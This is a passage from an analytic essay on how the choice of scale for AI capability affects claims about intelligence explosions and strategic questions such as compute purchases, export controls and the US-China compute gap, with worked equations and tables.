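In a different argument, about sublinear growth, Thorstad claims that intelligence rises more slowly than the computing capacities behind it. He cites the finding by Thompson, Ge and Manso that exponentially more computing brought linear gains in five domains. He adds that the number of transistors on the best circuits rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence were proportional to hardware, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent. Thorstad argues that anyone who says they did must name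 a notion of intelligence that makes the claim true, and explain why more intelligence in that sense would bring proportionally more ability to design intelligent systems.

This is a fair demand, but Thorstad's own metrics don't meet it. Two of the five results are Elo ratings, which are already logarithms. On the historical trend for chess, a 33-million-fold increase in computing speed corresponds to a gain of about 1,800 Elo points, which multiplies a program's odds against a fixed opponent by about 35,000. Thorstad invites defenders to supply metrics with consistent exponential growth and says that nobody has produced a plausible one. Playing strength in chess, measured in odds, is one such metric, and METR's time horizon is another.

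Neither of them shows that a system's ability to design AI grows exponentially, and Elo points, drilling success and errors in temperature forecasts don't show that it grows linearly. Thorstad suggests in a footnote that readers could use François Chollet's definition of intelligence, which is about how efficiently a system learns new skills, but he doesn't measure growth with it. His stronger point is that people who predict explosive growth have more to prove than people who doubt it.

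### Eighteen times the effort

The same problem affects Thorstad's reply to Bostrom. Thorstad cites an estimate by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that the research effort needed to keep Moore's law going rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. He concludes that hardware's recalcitrance has been increasing, not falling as Bostrom assumed.

Over those 43 years, a doubling every two years multiplies the number of transistors on a chip about three million times. Each doubling took 18 times as much effort at the end as at the start. But the best chips were also gaining about three million times as many transistors per year by the end, so the effort needed for each extra transistor fell about 165,000-fold. Bostrom defines recalcitrance per unit, while Thorstad's figure is per doubling, so whether recalcitrance rose or fell depends on whether we count transistors or doublings.

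Bostrom's model uses hardware, H, as the measure of intelligence and assumes that recalcitrance falls as 1/H. Corrected for the extra effort, the chip data imply that it fell as about 1/H^0.8. If research effort is proportional to H, the correction changes the growth rate of H from being proportional to H² to being proportional to H^1.8. H still goes to infinity at a finite date, so the correction for effort is far too small to prevent an explosion by itself.

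But if effort grows only with the logarithm of H, growth is proportional to H^0.8 · ln H, which is eventually slower than exponential. The two versions differ on how much more research a system with better hardware can do, a factual question that relabelling the intelligence scale can't settle. Thorstad's argument depends on research ability lagging far behind hardware. The chess data don't show this, partly because an owner of more hardware can also run more copies of the same researcher.

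### Growth equations on another scale

We can work out exactly which features of growth depend on the scale. Suppose intelligence follows dI/dt = Iᵃ from a starting level I₀, and let J = ln I. The chain rule gives

dJ/dt = (1/I) · Iᵃ = e^((a−1)J)

If a is 1, then I grows exponentially and dJ/dt is 1, so J rises in a straight line.

If a is above 1, the solutions are

I(t) = [I₀^(1−a) − (a−1)t]^(−1/(a−1))

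J(t) = −ln[I₀^(1−a) − (a−1)t] / (a−1)

Both go to infinity when the expression in square brackets reaches zero, which happens at

t* = I₀^(1−a) / (a−1)

For example, with a equal to 2 and a starting level of 1, I is 1/(1−t) and J is −ln(1−t). At t = 0.99, I has reached 100 and J only 4.6, but both go to infinity as t approaches 1, so taking the logarithm makes the growth look much less dramatic without delaying the time at which it becomes infinite.

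Rescaling intelligence by a power or root changes the growth equation less than taking a logarithm does. If K = Iᵖ for some positive p, the exponent in the equation changes from a to 1 + (a−1)/p. Squaring the scale, for instance, turns an exponent of 2 into 1.5. The exponent can move closer to 1 or further away, but it stays on the same side of 1.

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that growth can be faster than exponential without reaching infinity at a finite date. His example is dA/dt = A · ln A, where A is the exponential of an exponential and its logarithm grows exponentially. So whether growth counts as exponential or faster than exponential depends on the scale. Ord also warns against reading too much into rising growth rates, since a measure that grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next, 30% in the one after, and so on would never reach infinity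 at a finite date.

A score with a ceiling can completely hide a divergence. The table shows Bostrom's model on three scales, the last of which, I/(1 + I), has a ceiling of 1.

| Months | Intelligence | Natural logarithm | Score with a ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 7.5 | 2 | 0.7 | 67% |
| 12 | 3.8 | 1.3 | 79% |
| 15 | 8.2 | 2.1 | 89% |
| 17 | 25 | 3.2 | 96% |
| 17.97 | 1,000 | 6.9 | 99.9% |
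| 18 | Infinite | Infinite | 100% |

In the last column, the score doubles only once every 18 months and reaches 100% on the day that intelligence becomes infinite. Someone who watched only that benchmark would see scores approach the maximum, as they usually do on tests.

A measure can also go to infinity without an intelligence explosion. Ord gives the example of a system whose average time between failures goes to infinity, which only means that its reliability has reached 100%. METR's time horizon behaves somewhat like this. An infinite horizon would mean that a system never failed at the kinds of task in METR's collection, but the system could still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning. Ord calls two measures similar if each grows without limit whenever the other does. Similar measures all diverge on the same date, but that date may have no significance on other measures.

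| Claim | After taking a logarithm | On a scale with a ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| One system is more capable than another | Still true | Still true |
| A system reaches a named rival's level on a given date | Still true | Still true |
| Growth is exponential | False, since it is linear | False |
| Growth is accelerating | May be false | May be false |
| Growth goes to infinity on a given date | Still true | False, since the score reaches its ceiling |
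| One system is 100 times as intelligent as another | Meaningless without a new definition | Meaningless without a new definition |

### The time each generation takes

No physical process will reach infinity, but defenders of hyperbolic models only need the curve to fit over a wide range of capability before something stops the growth. Ord's main argument is that time, which has a well-defined unit, is the most likely thing to stop it.

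Each round of self-improvement takes time, whether a system redesigns its training process or a factory makes better chips. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time. An infinite number of rounds can fit into a finite period only if the rounds shorten quickly enough. In a model that Ord takes from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, AI researchers double the speed of computers in two years. They then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and all the remaining doublings are finished by the end of year four.

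If every round takes at least a week, capability cannot become infinite in a finite time, however much each round adds. Ord shows that the amount added hardly matters. If the n-th round takes 1/n years, even astronomically growing gains never produce a divergence, but if it takes 1/n^1.01 years, gains of just 1/n are enough. This result applies to every similar measure of capability, so a sceptic could argue against infinite growth without specifying a unit of intelligence. The argument is limited, however, because a thousandfold improvement needs only a finite number of rounds.

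### Counting researchers

Defenders of the intelligence explosion argument can also avoid choosing a unit of intelligence. A commenter on *Summary*, an Effective Altruism Forum post about Thorstad's paper, argued that the strongest versions of the argument start from the price of research rather than from intelligence. If investment in AI makes the equivalent of one researcher-year cheap fast enough, the amount of research could grow hyperbolically, and intelligence would rise with it on any scale. Researcher-years and dollars have ratio scales, unlike intelligence.

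Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu made a related argument about the whole economy in 2023. In a simple version, output is A · L, where A is technology and L is the number of AI workers. Doubling the workers doubles output, and doubling technology as well quadruples it. If society spends a fixed share s of output on more AI workers, their number grows at the rate s · A, which rises as technology improves. Growth can then be explosive even if new ideas become much harder to find. The argument assumes that AI can do most useful work and that money can always buy more AI workers, with no shortage of land, energy or other inputs.

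Researchers at Forethought, a research organisation, have asked whether software alone could be enough, with the number of chips held constant. As Ord explains, their models start from an equation by the economist Charles Jones:

dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β)

Here A is the efficiency of AI software, L is the amount of research labour and δ is a constant. The exponent λ is at most 1 and allows for researchers who duplicate each other's work. β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. Suppose AI systems do all the research at a human level. Doubling their efficiency lets the same computers run twice as many of them, so L = C · A, where C is compute. Substituting this gives

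dA/dt = δ · C^λ · A^(1+λ−β)

Growth speeds up if λ is greater than β, a condition researchers often write as λ/β > 1. This ratio, the returns parameter, is the number of times software efficiency doubles in the long run for each doubling of research input. The model includes diminishing returns to ideas, since β is positive, but they prevent an explosion only if they outweigh the growth in labour.

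### Estimating the returns

The usual way to estimate λ/β is from history. If efficiency has grown at a steady rate, then L^λ and A^β must have grown equally fast, so

λ/β = growth rate of efficiency / growth rate of research input

In the chip data above, transistors increased by a factor of three million for an 18-fold increase in effort, which gives a ratio of about 5. So Thorstad's main example of ideas getting harder to find is well above the threshold, assuming chips could do the research and factories could keep up with the designs.

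For AI software, whether growth accelerates depends on how we measure research input. Epoch AI estimates that better algorithms bring a threefold gain each year. If the relevant input is staff, and their number doubled each year, the ratio would be 1.6 and growth would accelerate. If the input is computing power for experiments, and it grew fourfold each year as training compute has, the ratio would be 0.8 and growth would slow down. These input growth rates are only illustrations, but they put the ratio on opposite sides of the threshold for accelerating growth.

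*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses a parameter σ to measure how easily researchers' labour can replace compute in AI research. If σ is above 1, an explosion driven by software looks at least possible. If σ is below 1, a fixed supply of compute limits the total research effort, no matter how many AI researchers there are. An explosion could then happen only if each discovery made further progress so much easier that even a constant number of human researchers could cause one. Elasticities such as σ compare percentage changes, so they don't depend on the units of labour or compute, but they require both to be measured on ratio scales.

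*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) uses a more recent figure of 0.39 for λ − β. The growth rate of software quality is then proportional to A^0.39, so quality must double about 8.5 times, or improve roughly 370-fold, before progress is ten times as fast. If AI took over all the research while efficiency was tripling each year, the tenfold speed-up would take about two years and one month, and software quality in the model would become infinite about three months later. The forecast is very sensitive to the exponent. At 0.1, the same speed-up would need 33 doublings, and at −0.1 progress would slow from the start.

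### The scale choice that remains

These models work without a unit of intelligence only as long as software improves by needing less compute to run. Ord says they describe an explosion of efficiency or labour, not of intelligence. He regards them as something like a lower bound, because AI researchers could also choose to make their successors smarter.

Real progress includes systems that can do things no earlier system could. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* initially includes both better researchers and more researchers in A, which requires an exchange rate between the two. Effective compute has the same problem when no amount of compute would let the old method match the new one.

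Whether growth accelerates can depend on how many doublings of the research workforce have the same effect as one doubling of software quality. If that number is m, the condition for acceleration is then mλ > β. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.75, growth slows when m is 1 (mλ = 0.6) and accelerates when m is 1.5 (mλ = 0.9). People can try to measure m by comparing what one stronger model and many weaker ones achieve on the same research project. It probably varies with the project, since a thousand mediocre mathematicians may never find a proof that one excellent mathematician would.

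### What labour models leave for Thorstad

Thorstad's paper separates the intelligence explosion from weaker economic claims, which he calls highly contentious but worth serious consideration. So he can accept much of the argument from research labour and still deny that it shows machines becoming orders of magnitude more intelligent. The commenter under *Summary* concedes this, but thinks it would matter just as much in practice if AI did orders of magnitude more intellectual labour than people. That seems right for many purposes, though not for a problem that needs one unusually good idea.

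He also argues that advocates have to show that rapid growth will last. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and in a famous model from 1960 it followed a hyperbola that reached infinity in 2026. Forecasters now expect population to level off at around 11 billion by 2100. Population has a natural unit, the person, so measurement was not the reason the 1960 forecast failed.

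Ord's mathematics supports him. Whether growth goes to infinity depends on the whole future relation between capability and progress, so no measurement over a limited range can confirm or rule it out. A λ/β above 1 today is some evidence of an explosion, but the ratio may fall as software approaches its limits. Chalmers defends the proportionality thesis with the example of Alan Turing, who was somewhat better at design than average and helped to produce the computer. Thorstad similarly objects that this is one observation from the earliest days of the field, when discoveries were easiest.

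Progress could become dangerously fast without any of this happening. Ord imagines AI speeding up research by a constant factor of ten, so that the curve keeps its shape but each year brings as much progress as humans alone would make in a decade. This speed-up is the same on every scale of capability, because measuring it only requires comparing the dates on which systems reach the same level.

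## Which scale answers which strategic question

Governments and companies can answer many other strategic questions without a unit of capability. When they choose the axes, the input should be something they can change, and the output should be something their decision depends on.

A chart of test loss against parameter count helps an engineer who is choosing the size of the next model and wants the lowest loss. It doesn't help an investor, who needs to know about revenue. A chart of record benchmark scores by date helps neither of them much, because it plots scores against time, which their decisions don't affect.

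Taken too literally, the test would exclude useful evidence. Nobody has revenue or accident figures for a model before its release, so benchmark scores may be the best guide to what it will do. For that purpose, it matters how well the scores predict outcomes, not whether their curve bends up or down.

### How the capability scale cancels out

Suppose that resources R determine capability, c = f(R), and that capability determines some result, y = h(c). Now relabel capability as c* = φ(c), where φ is any order-preserving rescaling. The two links become

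c* = φ(f(R)) and y = h(φ⁻¹(c*))

Putting the first into the second gives

y = h(φ⁻¹(φ(f(R)))) = h(f(R))

Rescaling capability doesn't change how results depend on resources, because the rescaling and its inverse cancel. The power law between compute and value is a special case, where a logarithm and an exponential cancelled.

The invented figures below show the same thing. They use Epoch AI's rough conversion of 5 index points to one doubling of the time horizon.

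| Compute | Capability index | Time horizon | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 140 | 1 hour | $1 billion |
| 10 | 150 | 4 hours | $3 billion |
| 100 | 160 | 16 hours | $9 billion |

An investor only needs to know that ten times the compute triples revenue, which is true whether capability is measured by the index or in hours. Revenue accelerates when plotted against the index, rising by $2 billion for the first 10 points and $6 billion for the next 10. Against hours, returns diminish, from $0.67 billion for each of the first three extra hours to $0.50 billion for each of the next twelve.

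The cancellation works only if both links use the same measure and that measure captures everything about a system that affects the result. If the first link uses pretraining loss and the second uses an index that also reflects reinforcement learning, the measures don't match. Even with a single index, two models with the same value can earn different amounts because one is cheaper to run. In such cases it is safer to estimate the link from resources to results directly.

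The scale for plotting the resources and results themselves has to depend on the decision being made, because the cancellation doesn't settle that either. A company repays its loans in dollars, for example, so it needs its results plotted on a linear dollar scale rather than a logarithmic one.

### Whether to buy the next tenfold

Suppose a company spends $1 billion on compute and earns V billion dollars from it, before subtracting that cost. If value grows as compute to the power k, ten times the compute costs another $9 billion and brings in V·(10ᵏ − 1) more. The purchase pays for itself if

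V > 9 / (10ᵏ − 1)

| k | Value after a tenfold increase | Current value needed for the purchase to pay |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.0× | $9.0 billion |
| 0.5 | 3.2× | $4.2 billion |
| 0.75 | 5.6× | $1.9 billion |
| 1 | 10× | $1.0 billion |

Returns to compute diminish in the first three rows, but the purchase can still be worthwhile in all of them. Whether it is depends on how much the company already earns as well as on the shape of the curve.

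The habit of thinking in tenfold steps comes from logarithmic axes. If k is 0.5 and V is $5 billion, the company makes a profit of $4 billion with its present compute and $5.8 billion with ten times as much. Its maximum profit is $6.25 billion, with 6.25 times its present compute. Someone who considered only a tenfold increase would approve it and spend $3.75 billion too much.

The company could also wait. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year since 2023. If that continues, the extra compute would cost about $6 billion a year from now, and the company could weigh the $3 billion saving against a year of lost sales.

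### What a rival with less compute loses

A government that controls chip exports can change how much compute a rival has, so the natural input is the ratio of its own compute to the rival's. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that Chinese models would match American ones in capability that year, while the United States kept far more total compute. If so, having less compute mainly limits how much a country can do with its models, which a comparison of the best models would miss.

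The size of the loss depends on the output. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) puts the American compute advantage over China at about 9 to 1. If both sides' models take the same compute to run, the United States can run nine times as many AI workers. Research speeds up less, because people and machines can't do all of it in parallel. Parrack estimates that a leading American lab with 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese one might do research 1.9 times as fast, which implies an exponent of about 0.5. If that exponent held at 9 to 1, research would be about three times as fast.

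The advantage can also grow once each side has set aside compute for research. Suppose China has 1 unit of compute and the United States has 9. If each uses half a unit for research, China has half a unit left to deploy and the United States has 8.5, or 17 times as much. Parrack argues from this that the United States can hold back frontier research for safety while continuing to deploy AI.

The ratio has to compare the parties that are competing. *Why America Wins*, from AI Futures Project, gives the United States 75% of the world's advanced AI chips and China 15%, a ratio of five. But it assumes that China gathers 10% of the world total into one national project, while the leading American project has 15 to 20%. The ratio between the two projects is only 1.5 to 2, which is why the forecast American lead is as short as three to six months. Epoch AI similarly estimates that OpenAI used only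 about 10 to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

Chip totals can also be a poor measure of how many agents a country can run. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while compute grew 2.6-fold. A rival cut off from the newer chips and software could fall further behind in the number of agents it can run than in compute.

### What a lead of some months is worth

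Time is useful for comparing policies that otherwise have no common unit. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* equates a tenfold compute advantage with a lead of one to two years. It estimates that current proposals for safety laws would add 1 to 2% to the cost of training, reducing a tenfold advantage to about 9.8-fold. At the essay's conversion rate, a 2% increase would shorten the lead by three to six days. The essay also considers chip exports that would cut the American advantage from 30-fold to 1.7-fold, which would shorten the lead by 15 to 30 months.

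The value of a month's lead depends on what the leader does with it. The essay describes a Chinese strategy of staying one to two years behind on models while putting AI to work faster in factories, robots and weapons. A nine-month lead in models is worth little to a country that takes three years longer to install them. Parrack also points out that a rival could take much or all of a research lead overnight by stealing a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained network, though the thief would still have fewer chips to run the model on.

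A lead measured in months of progress also lasts for less calendar time when research speeds up. Suppose one side is six months ahead and AI then makes both sides' research ten times as fast. The follower can cover the same technical distance in about 18 days. A hospital that needs three months to repair its software would have had enough time before the speed-up but not after it. For the hospital's planning, calendar time is the right scale, and "six months of progress at the old rate" would be misleading.

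### One stronger system or many weaker copies

A tenfold increase in effective compute can pay for more copies, faster copies or better ones, and Greenblatt's estimate for Redwood Research was one mixture of the three. Someone with a particular job to do can compare the options by their running cost per finished task. If attempts are independent, the average cost is

cost per solved task = (cost of running + cost of checking) / chance of success

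| | Stronger system | Weaker system |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of one attempt | $10 | $1 |
| Chance of success | 80% | 20% |
| Cost per solved task, with free checking | $12.50 | $5.00 |
| Cost per solved task, if each check costs $5 | $18.75 | $30.00 |

With these invented figures, the weaker system is the better buy when a computer can check the answers for free, as with a mathematical proof written in code, but the stronger system is the better buy when a person has to read every attempt.

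Independence is a doubtful assumption, since Nguyen and Fithian found that repeated attempts usually either all succeed or all fail. If the weaker system only ever solves the same fifth of the tasks, a thousand copies won't help with the rest. A buyer with free checking could still try the weaker system first and pass its failures to the stronger one. That would cost $9 per task on average instead of $10, assuming the stronger system can do everything the weaker one can.

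Such comparisons go out of date quickly. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of a given benchmark performance fell five- to tenfold a year, so the $10 attempt might cost $1 to $2 a year later. For research, a fair comparison between agents and people has to include human labour, compute for experiments and the cost of running the AI, as The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* explains. METR's "expenditure horizon" measures agents' cost-effectiveness in dollars. Early results on the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, were underwhelming.

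### Whether a system can do one particular thing

Some decisions depend on whether a system can do something specific, such as break into the controls of a power grid. Average returns are a poor guide to these decisions because capability gains have no effect until the system can do the task, at which point almost all of the effect appears.

An average success rate can hide a serious risk. If a model succeeds at an attack once in a thousand attempts, its score rounds to zero on any normal test. But an attacker who can make 1,000 independent attempts without getting caught has a 63% chance of at least one success. An attacker with 7% as much compute can make only 70 attempts and has about a 7% chance. If the model lacks some skill that the attack requires, extra attempts won't help either attacker.

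The choice of scale matters again when nobody knows where the threshold is. Suppose it lies somewhere between the present level of compute and 100,000 times that level. If it is equally likely to fall within each of the five orders of magnitude, the next tenfold increase has a 20% chance of crossing it. If it is equally likely to fall anywhere on a linear axis, the chance is below 0.01%. Benchmarks span similar widths on a logarithmic axis, which gives some support to the first assumption, though test designers may have produced that pattern themselves. A safety team would do better to test for the skill directly than to rely on either assumption.

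Time is often the useful scale once a system has crossed the threshold. *Data Insights* reports that the best open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, is six to seven months behind the best closed models on cyber tasks. If that lag holds for a particular kind of attack, defenders have about half a year from when a closed model can first carry it out to when anyone can download a model that can.

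The same page reports that polls in June and September 2026 found no detectable increase in the share of US adults who had experienced a cyber incident. That is reassuring about common crimes such as fraud, but a poll of the public would probably miss a single attack on a water plant, however serious.

### Horinger and Colossus 2 on four scales

In November 2026, Cottier and Bye estimated the capacity of one of China's largest AI data centres in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*. They used satellite images of cooling equipment to estimate the site's power capacity, then used Huawei's chip sales to work out which chips it was likely to contain. They estimated that it held about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older 910Bs, with a combined performance equal to 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) put the world's largest site, in Memphis,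 Tennessee, at the equivalent of 1,112,000 H100s in August.

| Way of expressing the gap | Horinger compared with Colossus 2 | Range from the 90% interval for Horinger | Policy conclusion it invites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage | 7% | 3% to 13% | Chip controls have worked and China is too far behind to matter |
| Ratio | 1 to 14 | 1 to 31, up to 1 to 8 | The United States should use its advantage by running many more AI workers |
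| Orders of magnitude | 1.1 behind | 0.9 to 1.5 | China is only about one step behind, so controls achieve little |
| Months | 26 behind | 21 to 35 | The United States has about two years to spend on safety or security |

The last row uses Epoch AI's finding that the record for the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Comparing the dates directly gives nearly the same answer. Google's site at Papillion held the record with about 80,000 H100-equivalents in August 2024, two years before Horinger reached that size.

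Other growth rates turn the same ratio into very different numbers of months.

| What grows | Growth per year | Time to grow 14-fold |
|---|---|---|
| Effective compute (training compute and algorithms) | 15× | 12 months |
| Training compute of frontier models | 5× | 20 months |
| Largest data centre | 3.3× | 26 months |
| Algorithms alone | 3× | 29 months |
| Compute of the chips sold each quarter | 2.5× | 34 months |

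An official may want to know when a developer limited to a site like Horinger could match what Colossus 2 makes possible today. The estimate is 29 months if the site never grows, or about 12 months if its compute grows as fast as the frontier's. Neither scenario is likely. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the site will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028. If it kept growing at that rate, it would take about seven years to reach the present size of Colossus 2, though a rate that depends on a few new buildings is weak evidence about growth in the 2030s.

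The same data help show which resource holds Huawei back. Horinger has 18% of the power capacity of Colossus 2 and cost 18% as much, but has only 7% of the compute. Huawei therefore needs about two and a half times as much money and electricity per unit of compute. Chip controls can affect that ratio, whereas restricting China's electricity supply would probably do less, because China has plenty of energy. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) makes a similar case for keeping the controls, arguing that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's production by 2027 would not bring it to half of Nvidia's output. But a large gap in chips shows only that the controls may be restricting an input. Whether the controls are worthwhile depends on what China would do with more chips.

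The compute at one site isn't a country's total. Cottier and Bye think two other Chinese data centres probably match or slightly exceed Horinger. Huawei had also sold about 907,000 of its 910C chips by the end of March 2026. At Cottier and Bye's rate of 0.76 H100-equivalents per chip, that is about 690,000 H100-equivalents, more than eight times Horinger's total. Meanwhile, Anthropic, SpaceX's AI division and the coding company Cursor share Colossus 2, so none of them necessarily has a 14-fold advantage over a developer using Horinger.

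National comparisons give a smaller gap. Freedom Frequency's *America and China* puts the American advantage at about seven to one and the lead in models at six to nine months. These figures are roughly consistent, since a sevenfold gap equals about nine months of growth if effective compute grows 15-fold a year. The gap in electric power is smaller still. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, count 56 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in the United States and over 24 in China, a ratio of 2.3. Their count includes data centres that do no AI work, and they note that published estimates for China differ 15-fold.

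The US-China AI rivalry looks closest when the gap is expressed as a percentage of model scores. The Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up* reports that Anthropic's best model leads its Chinese counterpart by 2.7%. As with IQ scores, such a percentage means nothing unless the scale has a true zero.

Even the basic comparison of sites is changing. *Trends in AI* now lists Colossus 2 at 1.5 million H100-equivalents. With that figure, Horinger's share would fall by about two percentage points, from 7% to 5%, which seems small. The ratio would rise from 14 to almost 19, and the lag from 26 months to about 29.

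### Limits, joint changes and extrapolation

Planners near the limits of money or power need a linear scale in dollars or megawatts, because a logarithmic axis shows every tenfold increase as the same size step. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) estimates that the largest American technology companies will spend some $670 billion on compute clusters this year, about 2% of US GDP. Ten times that would be 20% of GDP, and a hundred times would be twice GDP. Grid connections, permits and political opposition could stop growth before budgets do.

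When growth slows, the same lead in compute also represents more time. *Trends in AI* reports that growth in the compute of new chips slowed from roughly sixfold in 2023 to about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. A 14-fold gap equals about 18 months of growth at the old rate and 34 months at the new one. Building a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years either way, so a country that starts one today can't use it to close a gap within 18 months.

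The test is harder to apply when several inputs change together. *The Price of Progress* finds that prices fall five- to tenfold a year, but this combines the effects of competition, better hardware and better algorithms. After restricting the data to open models and removing hardware price declines, the paper attributes a gain of about threefold a year to algorithms. A developer who can change only the algorithms should therefore plan on roughly a threefold gain a year, not tenfold. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares this estimate with two others, which have halving times of six and eight months. The estimates agree closely, but *The Price of Progress* measured the price of running models, while Epoch AI's eight-month figure is for the compute needed to train them. Multiplying these two figures as if they were separate savings could count the same discovery twice.

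Measuring Nvidia's lead over Huawei by a single input can mislead. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need in large amounts, to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028. Over the same period, its advantage in compute per gigabyte of memory should grow from nearly threefold to ninefold. Multiplying the two gives a total compute advantage of a little over 200-fold in 2026 and about 100-fold in 2028. An official who tracked only memory would think Nvidia's lead had shrunk nearly sevenfold, when its lead in total compute had roughly halved.

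Extrapolation adds a separate risk. The exponent of 0.5 for research speed comes from a 3.5-fold difference between labs, and using it for a ninefold difference assumes that the same bottlenecks apply. Greenblatt notes that the best AI researchers seem to be much better than the median, but that returns could start to diminish sharply just beyond the human range. An actor who can buy three times the compute and measure the result before deciding whether to buy more doesn't need to extrapolate as far. But this isn't an option if a single step might cross a dangerous threshold.

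### When the outcome has no unit

Governments care about power and security, which have no agreed units either. In one of Anthropic's two published scenarios for 2028, democracies have a commanding lead in "model intelligence, adoption, and global distribution". A country could lead in adoption but trail in intelligence, and there is no agreed way to weigh one against the other. JPMorganChase proposes tracking indicators of where the competition is heading instead of snapshots of capability, which gives policymakers more evidence but not a common unit.

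Even research productivity is hard to measure. In its work on the expenditure horizon, METR (2026) cites self-reported productivity gains of about fourfold for Anthropic's Mythos Preview model and about twofold from METR's own study. Anthropic also reports an eightfold rise in the lines of code its staff merge. METR urges caution about all these figures and says that lines of code are difficult to convert into research productivity.

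The test still helps, because it pushes people to say which part of security they mean. A health ministry can count the days that hospitals are offline, and an army can count how many attacks it could stop at once. If one policy does better than another on every such measure, they can choose it without combining the measures. But officials who rely on counts may neglect harms that are hard to count, such as a gradual loss of political independence.

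A ranking isn't enough when the policies are gambles. Decision theorists' standard way to measure the intervals between outcomes is to ask what odds someone would accept. Let no lead count as 0 and a two-year lead as 1, and suppose a government must choose between a sure six-month lead and a gamble that yields either a two-year lead or none. If it would take the sure six months only when the chance of the two-year lead is 70% or less, the six-month lead counts as 0.7, and returns to extra months diminish steeply for that government. An ally might take the sure six months only when that chance is 10% or less. For the ally, most of the value comes from the later months, so returns accelerate. The two governments could agree on every figure for compute, capability and time and still disagree about the returns, because they want different things from a lead.
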